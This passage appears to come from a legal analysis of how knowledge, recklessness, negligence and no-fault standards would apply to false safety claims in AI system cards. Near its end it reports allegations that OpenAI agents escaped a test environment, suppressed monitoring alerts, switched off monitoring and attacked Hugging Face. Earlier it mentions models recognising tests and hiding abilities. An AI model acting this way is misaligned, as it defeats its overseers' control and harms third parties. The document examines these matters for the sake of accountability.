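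An AI developer could make a similar argument. An evaluator who received an alarming email might say it had seemed too vague to worry about. A court using the subjective test would have to decide whether that was true, and a clearer email would make the excuse harder to believe. Under the objective test, the evaluator could lose even if the court believed the excuse, as long as the danger was glaring. This standard would be easier to enforce, but courts would have to judge what a competent evaluator should have found obvious, an inquiry close to the one supporters of a knowing standard want to avoid.

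### Warning signs

Some warnings are direct evidence of whether a claim is true, while others are only reasons to check it. Four warnings are especially likely to come up in disputes about evaluation results.

A contrary internal result is usually the most serious warning, because someone at the company has already seen the model do what the report denies. Publishing anyway is not reckless if the evaluators first examined the result and honestly concluded that it was invalid, for example because the model had found the answers in a file on the test machine. An explanation first thought of after the lawsuit began would not show what the author believed when publishing.

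A specific objection from an outside evaluator is harder to ignore than a general one. If an evaluator writes that the model's score was still rising when its token budget ran out, the developer knows exactly why the published score may be too low. Harkonen received a warning of this kind from the chair of his clinical trial's monitoring committee. A developer can reject an outsider's criticism without being reckless, but only if it has considered the criticism and still believes its own claim.

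Known signs that the model recognised the test matter most when the claim depends on the model behaving normally. A developer that found evaluation awareness influencing many of its alignment tests, and did not know in which direction, would be reckless to state as fact that the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. The same finding would matter much less to a report that the model had completed a difficult task, since recognising a test does not explain how the model solved it.

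Suppose a developer plans 100 independent trials but stops after the model fails the first 20, because the launch is the next day. The 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is 14%, compared with 3% if the model had failed all 100. The developer can honestly publish the result if the report states that only 20 trials were run. However, publishing the conclusion that the full test was meant to support is reckless if the report's author realises that the shorter test may not support it.

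### The four authors

The example report's claim that the model "does not have this capability" would have these consequences under the two kinds of recklessness:

| Author | Risk must be conscious | Obvious risk is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of the 5 out of 20 | Liable | Liable |
| Was warned | Liable if the author understood that the claim might well be false | Liable if the warning made the danger obvious |
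| Never asked | Not liable | Usually not liable |
| Was careful | Not liable | Not liable |

A recklessness standard matters most for the author who was warned. Nobody has to prove wilful blindness, because it is enough that the author took the colleague's remark seriously and published anyway. Leaving a message unopened could be enough if the author had a fair idea of what was in it. Even a remark in a corridor might be enough if the colleague said that the other team had got the model through several of the tasks.

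The author who never asked is much like the auditors in *Hochfelder*, who failed to find a rule that a better audit would have revealed. This author is not liable if only conscious risks count. If obvious risks count too, liability depends on the company. Publishing a flat denial without contacting another team could be reckless if everyone knows that team exists to test every model with the best tools. But if the second test was a one-off research project in another office, the author was merely careless not to find it.

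The careful author is safe under either version, because nothing pointed to the later technique.

### Whether every claim is reckless

Frontier developers know that their tests may be wrong, and Google DeepMind's researchers and Anthropic have both said so. If knowing of that risk is enough to make a false statement reckless, an honest developer might seem to have no defence whenever one of its claims turns out to be wrong.

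Crowell & Moring's *High Court Opens Up Uncertainty on FCA Recklessness* points out that *SuperValu* did not define a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". ArentFox Schiff's *Supreme Court Again Tightens FCA Intent, But Tricky Questions Linger* criticizes the lack of guidance for companies facing a "coin-flip decision" about whether their conduct is legal. If a safety team privately estimated a 15% chance that an inability claim was wrong, nobody could say with confidence whether a court would consider that risk substantial. Evaluators who write down such doubts could also be giving an investigator evidence.

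But knowing that evaluations are fallible is different from doubting a particular result. Suppose a system card contains 20 independent claims and its author is 95% sure of each. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 64%, so the author should expect a mistake somewhere. The author still honestly believes every claim and has no reason to think any particular one is likely to be false. A court should therefore consider the risk that the disputed claim was false, rather than the risk that the card contained an error.

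The developer can also state the doubt. A speaker is reckless when they assert something as fact while aware that they do not know whether it is true. If the author who was warned had written that the model "completed none of 20 tasks in our tests, but we have not reviewed another team's results, which may differ", the sentence would have been accurate and would not have hidden the risk. Adding this caveat would have taken a minute, so the risk of leaving it out is also hard to justify. A company that would be embarrassed to publish the caveat can review the other team's results first.

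The disclosed doubt has to be the one the author actually has. A general statement at the front of the system card that all evaluations have limitations would not disclose that a colleague had reported contrary results. Writing that the model "may perform better with other tools" would not excuse an author who knew that it already had. The team with the 15% estimate would be safest publishing the estimate and the reasons for it, and describing the model's inability as the team's judgment rather than as an established fact.

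## The case for requiring reasonable care

Knowledge and recklessness standards usually don't cover an author who never asked colleagues about the results. In the example report, one message to colleagues would have uncovered the 5 out of 20 result, which nobody outside the company could have found. Supporters of a negligence standard think a developer should have to ask before it tells the public that its model lacks a dangerous capability.

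Supporters of a reasonable care requirement begin with the developer's control over the evaluation. The developer chooses the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts, keeps the logs and decides what to publish, while most readers cannot repeat the test. The people who rely on a wrong claim may also bear much of the loss. A hospital that read the example report might postpone a security upgrade, leaving it less safe than if the developer had published nothing.

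Careless mistakes in system cards are also quite likely. McCaslin and colleagues describe several teams and outside evaluators working on these reports under intense commercial time pressure. That pressure is a better argument for requiring care than the scandals the paper cites, such as Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and Merck's concealment of data about its drug Vioxx. Those companies acted deliberately, so a knowledge standard would have covered them.

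Under a well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), reasonable care requires a precaution only if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose there is a 10% chance that another team has a contrary result, and a 0.1% chance that publishing a wrong claim would contribute to a $100 million attack. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.001 × $100 million, or $10,000. Asking every team costs perhaps a few hundred dollars in staff time, so reasonable care requires the developer to ask. On the same figures, the developer would not have to spend $5 million looking for new elicitation methods. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the formula works better for cheap, obvious precautions than for those whose cost is close to the expected loss.

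### Negligence in securities and tort law

American securities law already punishes some careless statements. The defendant in *Aaron v. SEC* was a brokerage manager who supervised the sales staff and kept the "due diligence" files on companies whose shares the firm traded. Two salesmen falsely told investors that one of those companies, Lawn-A-Mat, was going to make a new type of small car. Lawn-A-Mat's lawyer telephoned Aaron twice to complain, but Aaron did little to stop the salesmen.

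In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had sued Aaron under several provisions, including section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers offers and sales of securities. The U.S. Supreme Court held that whether the SEC had to prove a culpable state of mind depended on the wording of each provision. Section 17(a)(1) forbids any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud", which describes intentional wrongdoing, so the SEC had to prove a culpable state of mind. Section 17(a)(2) forbids obtaining money or property through an untrue statement or a misleading omission, and section 17(a)(3) forbids conduct that "operates or would operate as a fraud" on the buyer. Those two provisions describe the speaker's conduct and its effect on buyers, not the speaker's intent, so the SEC did not have to prove a culpable state of mind under them. A 1986 law-review note,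 *Culpability in Implied Private Actions Under § 17(a)*, reads the decision as letting the SEC proceed on negligence alone.

Aaron resembles the author who was warned, and a court might well have found him reckless. Under a negligence standard, though, the SEC could win without proving how he had understood the two calls.

The state AI bans are worded more like section 17(a)(2) than section 17(a)(1). They forbid making a false or misleading statement and have no language about schemes or intent. *Aaron* therefore somewhat supports reading them without a knowledge requirement, although it does not bind state courts. Section 17(a) itself would cover a system card only in connection with an offer or sale of securities, for example if a developer used the card to help sell its shares.

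Customers can instead sue for negligent misrepresentation, which section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American judge-made law, describes. A business that supplies false information to guide other people's business decisions is liable for the financial losses of those who justifiably relied on it, if the business did not take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information. The author who never asked was careless in obtaining the information. An author who had all the results but put the wrong model's score in the table was careless in communicating it.

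Section 552 limits who can recover. A bank that asks a developer whether its model can attack the bank's network, and buys access because of the answer, probably qualifies. A stranger who finds the system card online probably does not, because the supplier must have meant to guide that person or a limited group that includes them. But if the supplier has a public duty to give the information, liability extends to the people the duty protects. Customers could argue that the state laws create such a duty by requiring large developers to publish risk assessments. The argument is untested, and a court might be reluctant to accept it because the New York and Illinois acts rule out private lawsuits brought under them.

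### Whether the good-faith exception is a negligence rule

The California and New York exception is most naturally read as requiring both good faith and reasonableness, which makes it work much like a negligence rule. New York's amending bill gives this reading some further support, because its statement of purpose refers to developers "taking due care" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks, which is close to Hand's test. But that passage is about developing and deploying models, not publishing results, so it does not settle how to read the exception.

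Unlike a plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case, the attorney general does not have to show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. The exception also separately requires good faith, so a developer with excellent tests could lose if the people who approved its claim did not believe it.

A more important difference is that the exception requires the *statement* to be reasonable and does not directly require good testing. A developer that ran one quick test could write "the model completed none of 20 tasks with basic tools, and we did no further testing". The testing might be poor, but the sentence would be reasonable because it claims no more than the test supports. The same test could not justify writing that the model "does not have this capability". A court can therefore often decide whether the testing could support the sentence without deciding how much testing is enough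 in general.

The phrase "under the circumstances" leaves some room for argument about deadlines. A developer may reasonably publish an urgent warning about a newly discovered danger before finishing its checks. A launch date that the developer chose itself seems a weaker excuse for publishing an unchecked reassurance.

### The objection that no standard of care exists

Courts can judge doctors and accountants against long-established professional standards. Evaluators have no comparable standards, and critics fear that judges would invent one after something went wrong.

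There is good evidence for the critics' premise. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, states that there is "no agreed way to judge" whether such safeguards are effective. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work, concluded that inconsistent reporting often leaves essential questions unanswered, and proposed another reporting format. McCaslin and colleagues concede that there is little consensus on how to interpret evaluation results.

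Still, a court would have some existing standards to draw on. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to run evaluations that are at least state of the art, and to put as much effort into elicitation as realistic attackers could. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments, which McCaslin and colleagues recommend as a way to avoid basic faults in a test's setup. New York requires large developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and "industry consensus best practices", so a court could start with the standards the developer named.

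STREAM, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues for chemical and biological tests, is the most detailed of these. Each of its 28 criteria has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a full version, worth one. For elicitation, a developer earns the half point by listing its methods, including how it prompted the model and sampled answers and whether it provided any tools. The full point also requires details such as limits on time or tokens and, where possible, examples of the prompts.

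Developers met fairly few of the STREAM criteria in 2025. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from that spring with STREAM, which came out later that year. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, all three then discussed the scores, and they invited the companies to object.

| Report | Evaluation | Criteria at least partly met |
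|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocol questions | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |

All three companies failed the same seven criteria on every test, including giving full details of elicitation and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. At least one company met or partly met each of the other 16, which shows that much of what STREAM asks for was possible. Reed and colleagues caution that they examined only three reports, that reasonable people could score them differently, and that reporting seemed to be getting more detailed over time.

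If reasonable care required full marks, all three companies would have been careless, but requiring only what every company already did would let the industry keep the standard low by staying vague. Common practice is good evidence of what is reasonable, but a whole industry can neglect a cheap and useful precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tug owners responsible for coal barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply them.

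STREAM scores should not decide liability by themselves either. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess reporting, so a developer could describe a bad test in full and still score well. *Evaluation Cards*, the 2026 proposal for documenting evaluations, includes the same warning about its own completeness scores.

Two of the examples in the audit show how a court could distinguish carelessness from problems that are clear only in hindsight. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, using questions with a single correct choice. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct choice. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden an improvement. But SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, and OpenAI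 had stated which format it used, so it would be unfair to call OpenAI careless for using the easier one.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The expert scores came from sources published before Google's report, so Google could have looked them up. Whether the omission made any sentence misleading is a separate question, since Google had not claimed that the model was worse than an expert.

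### What a careful report would contain

The overlap between these standards and current practice suggests a minimum that developers could reasonably be expected to meet. A careful report about a dangerous capability would:

- identify the model version tested and any important differences from the released one;
- state which safeguards were on, and how often the model refused if refusals affected the score;
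- list the main elicitation methods, including tools, number of attempts, and limits on time or tokens;
- give the number of tasks and runs, with a measure of uncertainty;
- provide a comparison, such as expert scores or an earlier model's;
- report results from importantly different test conditions, or state that nobody tested them;
- claim no more than this evidence supports.

Before writing, the author would also have to ask the company's other teams whether they had tested the model, and check a sample of failed attempts to see whether a broken tool or a scoring error had caused them.

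This minimum would be demanding but not unrealistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the company ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one hacking benchmark because of infrastructure problems, and that it ran 16 attempts at each challenge in another test. It also reports that an earlier model refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions in one biology test, which explained an apparent dip in that model's score. OpenAI counts such refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that they don't hide a capability.

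Outside evaluators disclose similar details. SecureBio states in its published principles that it reports which model configurations it could use and tells readers when its access was too limited for a proper assessment. In one report, SecureBio said it had tested the more recent of two pre-release checkpoints, with extra-high reasoning effort, on four benchmarks.

The item about different test conditions matters most in the example report. STREAM's minimum requires developers either to report the results of major variations, such as giving the model different tools, or to state that they did no such testing. To do either truthfully, the report's author would have had to ask the other team.

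Experts still disagree about much beyond this minimum, including how much elicitation is enough. McCaslin and colleagues generally let developers choose between average and maximum scores, but suggest that the maximum may matter more for dangerous capabilities, where a single harmful answer can do damage. Reed and colleagues want developers to publish in advance what evidence would indicate a higher level of risk, but accept that some developers have good reasons to prefer a more holistic judgment to fixed thresholds. On such questions, a court should probably accept any method that a respectable group of evaluators would defend, as long as the developer discloses its choice and words its conclusion accordingly.

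### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 shows how hard it can be to apply a standard of care to a framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The company did so because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

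Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework required special safeguards at this level against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards, breaking commitments that SB 53 made binding.

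OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card, OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explained that it meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

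The evidence on autonomy was thin. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion.

Other results in the same card suggested the opposite. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But in tests by the security company Irregular, the model solved none of a set of challenges that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Carrying out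 long attacks in a simulated network may also differ from the kind of autonomy the framework refers to.

Under a knowing standard, OpenAI would have a strong defence if it sincerely read the framework the way it described. A negligence standard would also require the reading to be reasonable. OpenAI's position is stronger on the model's autonomy than on its own compliance. It wrote only that it did "not yet have evidence" of long-range autonomy, and it disclosed the claim's main limitation, that its tests were weak, in the same section. A flat statement that the model lacked long-range autonomy would have been much harder to defend on the same evidence.

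The compliance claim is more doubtful, because a careful company that notices an ambiguity in its safety rules can amend them before it releases the model. The states' laws let a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI instead explained its intended meaning in the card and promised clearer wording later. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate if the framework had required full safeguards, so its compliance depended on its reading of the rule and its judgment about autonomy.

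Even an honest, carefully worded statement would not protect OpenAI from liability if it had broken its own framework. Large developers can face a penalty for failing to follow their frameworks, and the good-faith exception applies only to statements.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The caption of its later lawsuit against OpenAI does not cite SB 53.

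### The four authors under a negligence standard

Under a reasonable care standard, the author who knew about the 5 out of 20 result and the author who was warned by a colleague are both liable for writing that the model "does not have this capability". A careful evaluator would not have published that sentence after seeing the result, or without following up the warning. Nobody has to prove how serious the second author thought the warning was.

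Requiring reasonable care extends liability to an author who never asked about the company's other test results. A developer that publishes safety claims can keep a shared register of its tests. Failing to keep one may itself be careless, which answers the objection that the company had dozens of research teams and no record of who had tested what. Courts can judge the company by its procedures, without having to combine what several employees knew or find one who knew the truth.

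Some searches would fail despite reasonable effort. If the author had checked the register and asked every team that normally tests models, but one researcher had run the 20 tasks and told nobody, the company would have a good defence.

The careful developer is not liable. The technique that later let the model complete 12 tasks did not exist when the developer published, so reasonable testing could not have included it. A judge who already knows about the technique may think it was obvious all along. The developer can reduce this risk with evidence from the time showing which tools were publicly available, what other developers were using and what its own testers tried. If three published papers had already described the technique, the developer's defence would be much weaker.

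### When a later discovery calls for correction

Once the company learns that the model can complete 12 of the 20 tasks, there is a new question of whether it must correct the careful author's sentence. American securities law offers a partial guide. Some courts require a company to correct a statement that was false when made, even if the mistake was innocent, once the company discovers the error. They are less willing to make it update a statement that was true when made but later became outdated.

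This distinction works badly for the example report, because whether the sentence was false from the start or became false later depends on what "capability" means. A security team that relies on the system card faces the same risk either way.

It would be more sensible to ask whether people still rely on the claim and whether the new result is material. The EU Code takes a similar approach. Signatories agree to update the model reports they give the EU's AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined their case for accepting a model's risks. The American state laws have no equivalent duty for public statements about a model that has not changed.

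Under such a test, the result of 12 out of 20 clearly requires a correction while the model is in use, since it is three times the developer's threshold. A smaller improvement might not, especially if the developer had warned readers to expect one. STREAM calls for developers to predict how much a model's performance could improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if they plan to release the model openly. If a developer had forecast that the model might soon complete one or two tasks, and it then completed one, readers would learn little from a correction.

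The developer also needs time to check the discovery, because a false alarm could mislead readers as much as a false reassurance. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and 30 days to publish a change to their framework. Neither deadline covers a newly discovered capability that has not yet caused harm, but 30 days seems a reasonable outer limit for a result the developer can reproduce in an afternoon. Within a few days, the developer could note in the system card that it is reviewing the claim.

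A correction does not have to reveal the technique. The developer could write that the model "can complete at least 12 of the 20 tasks with a newly discovered method", and give the details to a government institute. If the developer has released the model openly, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, so a prompt correction may be the only way to warn the people who run them.

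## The case for liability without proof of fault

A hospital that postpones a security upgrade because of the example report runs the same risk whether the developer lied, was careless or did everything right. For this reason, supporters of no-fault liability argue that if a claim on a developer's website is materially misleading, the authorities should be able to get it corrected without first proving what a group of engineers knew when they wrote it.

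The argument is strongest for orders to stop or correct a claim, because they protect future readers and can be issued without accusing anyone. Once somebody shows that the careful author's model can complete 12 of the 20 tasks, the old sentence may mislead every new reader, and the developer might need only an hour to correct it. Fault-based standards are poorly suited to this case because the author did nothing wrong by publishing the sentence, and it is uncertain whether leaving it online counts as making the claim again.

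Making the developer pay can also be justified because it chose the riskier wording. It could have written only that the model completed none of the 20 tasks in its tests, which would have stayed true whatever anyone discovered later. Instead, it wrote that the model lacks the capability, which reassures customers more. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers publish 100 carefully tested claims of this kind, later discoveries refute five of them, and each refuted claim costs $1 million. The average cost is $50,000 per claim. A developer that values the confident wording more than that can keep it, and the others can avoid the cost by using the narrower sentence. No-fault liability can therefore make developers pay for overconfidence without any inquiry into what they knew or believed.

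### Deception and prior evidence under the FTC Act

American consumer law already imposes liability without proof of fault in some cases. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC defines an advertisement as deceptive if it misstates or leaves out something material in a way that would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what consumers buy or how they use it. The advertiser's knowledge is not part of the definition, and the FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive.

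The FTC can stop a blameless advertiser's misleading claim, but it generally needs evidence of some fault to obtain refunds. ANA, a trade association for advertisers, explains in an outline of the agency's powers that the FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction under section 13(b) of the Act. But in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that section 13(b) does not let the agency recover consumers' losses. To obtain refunds for an ordinary deceptive claim, the FTC must use a slower procedure and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

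The FTC also requires substantiation, so an advertiser must have adequate evidence for a factual claim before making it. The rule comes from a 1972 case about Pfizer's claim that its sunburn treatment could anaesthetise nerves in the skin. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note, quotes the agency's warning that a claim without a reasonable basis breaks the law "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true". A developer that ran no tests and announced that its model could not help hackers would break this rule even if the model turned out to be harmless.

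How much evidence an advertiser needs depends partly on the ad's wording. If the ad states or implies a certain level of support, such as independent testing, the advertiser must have it. Otherwise the FTC assumes that consumers expect a "reasonable basis" for the claim, and what counts as reasonable depends on the benefits and costs of substantiating it. The law firm Davis+Gilbert lists the factors from the Pfizer case: the type of claim, the type of product, the benefits of a truthful claim, how easily the company could get evidence, the consequences if the claim is false, and how much evidence experts would consider reasonable.

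These rules cover commercial conduct, so they would apply most clearly to a safety claim on a sales page or in a letter to a customer. A developer could argue that a technical report written for researchers is not advertising. That argument would be weaker if the developer's sales staff sent the report to customers to win their business.

### Accuracy claims by Workado and Pieces

The FTC applied both rules to an AI accuracy claim in its case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from AI programs. In testing, the tool was about 53% accurate on non-academic AI-generated text, little better than chance. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that the alleged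 cause was the training data, which consisted only of academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT, although Workado had advertised that it included material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy.

The FTC alleged that the accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for it at the time. Neither allegation required the agency to show that anyone at Workado knew the true figure. Even a fairly careless company could have discovered the problem by testing the detector on 20 AI-written marketing texts. A tool that was 53% accurate would make at least five mistakes in such a test about 99% of the time, while one that was 98% accurate would almost never make that many. The FTC could probably have won under a negligence standard too, but it would have had to argue about what testing a careful company does.

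The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and send the agency compliance reports. The agency's summary of the proposed order includes no fine, but says Workado must post a description of the supporting evidence within a day of making a claim. A similar order against an AI developer would require something like a short system card for every safety claim in its advertising.

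Texas investigated a more ambitious claim under its consumer protection law. Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, had claimed that its products hardly ever "hallucinated", or produced false or misleading text. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a customer would need the definitions of "critical" and "severe" to know how the claims differed. Four major Texas hospitals gave Pieces their patients' data because of its claims, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

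Showing that an error rate is very low takes a great deal of evidence. By the same calculation that gives an upper bound of 14% after 20 failures, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to put the upper bound at 1 per 100,000. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for this check, but reviewing 300,000 by hand would have been a huge job.

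The attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate, Healthcare Dive reports. The company signed an assurance of voluntary compliance without a financial settlement. Under the agreement, Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The state could therefore get future customers better information without determining whether the old figures were accurate.

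If the allegations are true, both companies exaggerated how well their products worked. Developers reporting on dangerous capabilities are tempted to understate them instead, but consumer law would treat a material error in either direction the same way, since a misleadingly low hacking score can also affect a customer's decision.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that lawmakers chose broad language so that the law could cover new forms of deception. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the California Supreme Court explained that a practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive members of the public. A court can order a business to stop such a practice without proof that the business knew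 its statement was false or that anyone relied on it.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI under this law on November 16, 2026. The suit follows a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment. According to the attorney general, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents for weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that the company misled people by describing its monitoring as robust and its test environments as secure.

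Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The state says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

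OpenAI replies that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem since July, and that the state is singling it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the company says it published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

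OpenAI's reply would matter more under a fault standard. Other laboratories' difficulties may help show that a careful company could have suffered the same escapes, and OpenAI's openness after July may affect what order a court thinks necessary, but neither shows that its earlier assurances were accurate. A stronger defence might be that OpenAI never promised as much as the state alleges. The complaint's introduction gives the assurance of "strict control" and "constant oversight" in the state's own words, so a court would have to compare that wording with what OpenAI published. For example, "we monitor our tests" is a much weaker promise than "we watch every test at all times".

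How much the number of incidents matters also depends on the promise. Eighty losses of control could be a high or low rate, depending on how many tests OpenAI ran, so the figure alone does not show that its controls were poor. But a single unwatched test would contradict a promise of constant oversight.

The alleged assurances were about how OpenAI ran its tests, while the example report is mainly about what a test found. No-fault liability is easier to justify for a claim about how a company ran its tests, because the company can check its own conduct before publishing and no later scientific discovery will make the claim false.

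| Claim | Evidence the developer can check first | Could a new technique show it was wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our staff watched every test" | Staffing records and monitoring logs | No |
| "The model completed none of the 20 tasks" | Test logs | No |
| "The model does not have this capability" | Its own tests and other known results | Yes |

Press accounts of California's suit describe only two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state could still use SB 53, because the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law lets it rely on breaches of other laws. But the "fraudulent" branch has no exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so an assurance that SB 53 would excuse could still be a fraudulent practice.

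The penalties also differ. California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so one defendant would need 400 violations to reach SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be worth far more. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. It need not prove knowledge to get an injunction, but it has a reason to allege it because a judge setting penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can consider how wilful the misconduct was.

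According to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, Florida's consumer protection law also lets the state obtain an injunction without proving wilfulness, but a penalty of up to $10,000 requires a wilful violation, meaning that the business knew or should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI is mainly about the marketing of ChatGPT as reliable and safe for families, so it is a less direct precedent for evaluation reports. Four nonprofits also sued five developers under California's Unfair Competition Law in November. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they first agree with the developers' warnings about catastrophic risk and argue that the companies cannot control what they are building.

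### Statements to investors under section 11

Investors can bring a no-fault claim for much larger sums. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the SEC. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, the provision at issue in *Omnicare*, buyers can sue if any part of the statement was materially untrue or misleading when it took effect. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Buyers usually don't have to show that they read the statement.

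Individual directors, unlike the company, have a defence if they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe what the company said. The same false statement can therefore make the company liable without fault while its directors are held to something close to a negligence standard. Section 11 also covers some pure omissions, as the Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie*, because it forbids leaving out a material fact that the rules require the company to state.

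Suppose investors bought 50 million shares at $40 and still held them when they sued, with the shares then worth $30. The starting figure for damages is the $10 fall per share, or $500 million in total. The company can reduce this by proving that something else caused part of the fall. If it proved that a general decline in technology shares caused $8 of the fall, it would owe $100 million, which is 100 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

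At least one frontier developer, Anthropic, has discussed evaluations in such a filing. It publicly filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In an earlier draft, the company called models' possible awareness of its tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a passage telling investors that AI might progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate new models. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic also told investors it might discover some capabilities only after release.

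These passages describe the limits of testing and do not promise that a model is safe, so they are much less likely to prove false than a flat claim that a model cannot do something. But if a company warned that it *might* discover a dangerous capability after release, when it had already found one and didn't disclose it, investors could argue that the warning was a misleading half-truth. They would not have to prove that whoever drafted the warning knew about the discovery.

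The example sentence would fall under section 11 only if the developer put it in the registration statement. A system card on the company's website is not part of that document unless the company includes it. The court would judge the sentence as of the date the registration statement took effect, so a later technique would help investors only if it showed that the sentence was untrue then.

### The four authors without proof of fault

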